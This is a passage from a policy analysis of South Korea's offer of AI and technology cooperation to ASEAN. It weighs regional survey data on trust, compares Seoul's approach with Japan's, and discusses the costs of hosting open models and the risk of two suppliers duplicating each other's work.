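One 2026 survey question did include Korea. Asked whom they most trusted to champion free trade, 1.3 per cent of respondents (about 26 of some 2,000) chose South Korea, the lowest share among the ten answers in Databoks' *ASEAN is most trusted to advocate for a global free trade agenda* (2026). Japan got 10.4 per cent. The percentages add up to about 100, so each person evidently picked one name, and someone who trusts Korea a good deal could still have picked ASEAN or China. The result suggests that few people think of Korea first, but it doesn't show that they distrust it.

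Respondents preferred the European Union and Japan as partners to balance the United States and China, according to Fulcrum. The same commentary found that the region is turning to partners that offer something specific. That finding is more hopeful for Seoul, because a country can rank low overall and still be the best source of memory chips or factory robots.

### Is Korea a welcome middle option?

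The case for Korea is that it has advanced technology and no ambition to lead the region. A government that buys from Korea doesn't take a side between the United States and China, or at least not as visibly. Lee and Ko describe Korea's wider policy as cooperation on an "equal footing", with less one-sided assistance.

Korea may be easier to work with than Japan for ASEAN members with close ties to China. Takaichi told ASEAN's leaders that militarisation and coercion in the South China Sea caused serious concern, and she raised Taiwan. The reported passages of Lee's speech to ASEAN contain nothing similar, although he spoke about rules for the South China Sea at the East Asia Summit the next day. Cambodia and Laos might prefer Lee's tone, but the Philippines may well prefer Takaichi's because it faces Chinese ships in its own waters.

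Winning trust in Southeast Asia takes more than a lack of great-power ambitions. Japan occupied most of the region during the Second World War and is now its most trusted major partner. In the 1977 Fukuda Doctrine, Japan promised never to become a military power again and to treat Southeast Asian countries as equals, and it followed this with decades of aid and investment. Korea has a much less painful history in most of the region, but each new president renames its ASEAN policy.

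The objection about American chips is sound, but it applies equally to Japan. Neither Korea nor Japan can promise an AI system free of American technology, and both have agreed to help Washington export its own. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* describes Japan's programme as a pragmatic but "suboptimal" buffer against great-power rivalry, which delays the effects without replacing American or Chinese technology. The same seems true of Korea's offer, since a Korean contract would not restore a country's supply of Nvidia chips if Washington stopped selling them.

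#### Can Korea compete with free models?

A Korean company can't undercut a Chinese model that is free to download, but the download is a small part of what a ministry spends to use a model. Running one day and night on eight rented processors at $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours), not counting pay for the engineers who keep the service working. The ministry would pay this whether the model is Chinese, American or Korean.

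Korea could therefore compete by paying for the computing and the engineers. KADIF may still have about $13.3 million for two projects under review, enough to rent such a server for each of the 11 members for more than five years. A sensible programme would let the ministry choose the model, even a Chinese one. The Korean government might find that hard to defend to taxpayers, who would expect their money to promote Korean AI.

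Another reason to pay for a Korean model is that one trained in China may avoid questions or slant its answers on subjects such as the South China Sea, which would be a problem for a Vietnamese or Philippine school. Running the Chinese model on a local machine keeps the data in the country but does not change the answers. Korean developers would need to show that their models handle such questions better, in Vietnamese or Tagalog as well as in Korean.

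#### One supplier among several

ASEAN governments can accept help from all four countries, and most will. The value of Korea's offer therefore depends on what it adds to the other three. It adds fairly little in Singapore or Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies are already competing. In Laos, Cambodia or Timor-Leste, a few trained engineers and a paid-for server could make a visible difference.

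A second Asian supplier also gives small countries some bargaining power. Cambodia has agreed to work with Japan on a Khmer model, and it could ask what Korea would contribute before settling the terms. But the two suppliers risk duplicating each other's work, since both train cyber security staff and coast guards and both now promise local AI ecosystems. If a ministry has only five computing specialists, they could spend much of their time at the two countries' workshops.

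Japan and Korea could share the work instead. Japan could pay Cambodian linguists to collect and check Khmer text, and the developers could adapt the model on the Korean-funded supercomputer in Jakarta. The two countries could arrange this through the existing meetings of ASEAN, Chinese, Japanese and Korean foreign ministers. At the July 2026 meeting, the ministers encouraged further support for the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030, the bloc's common plan for digital development, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026).
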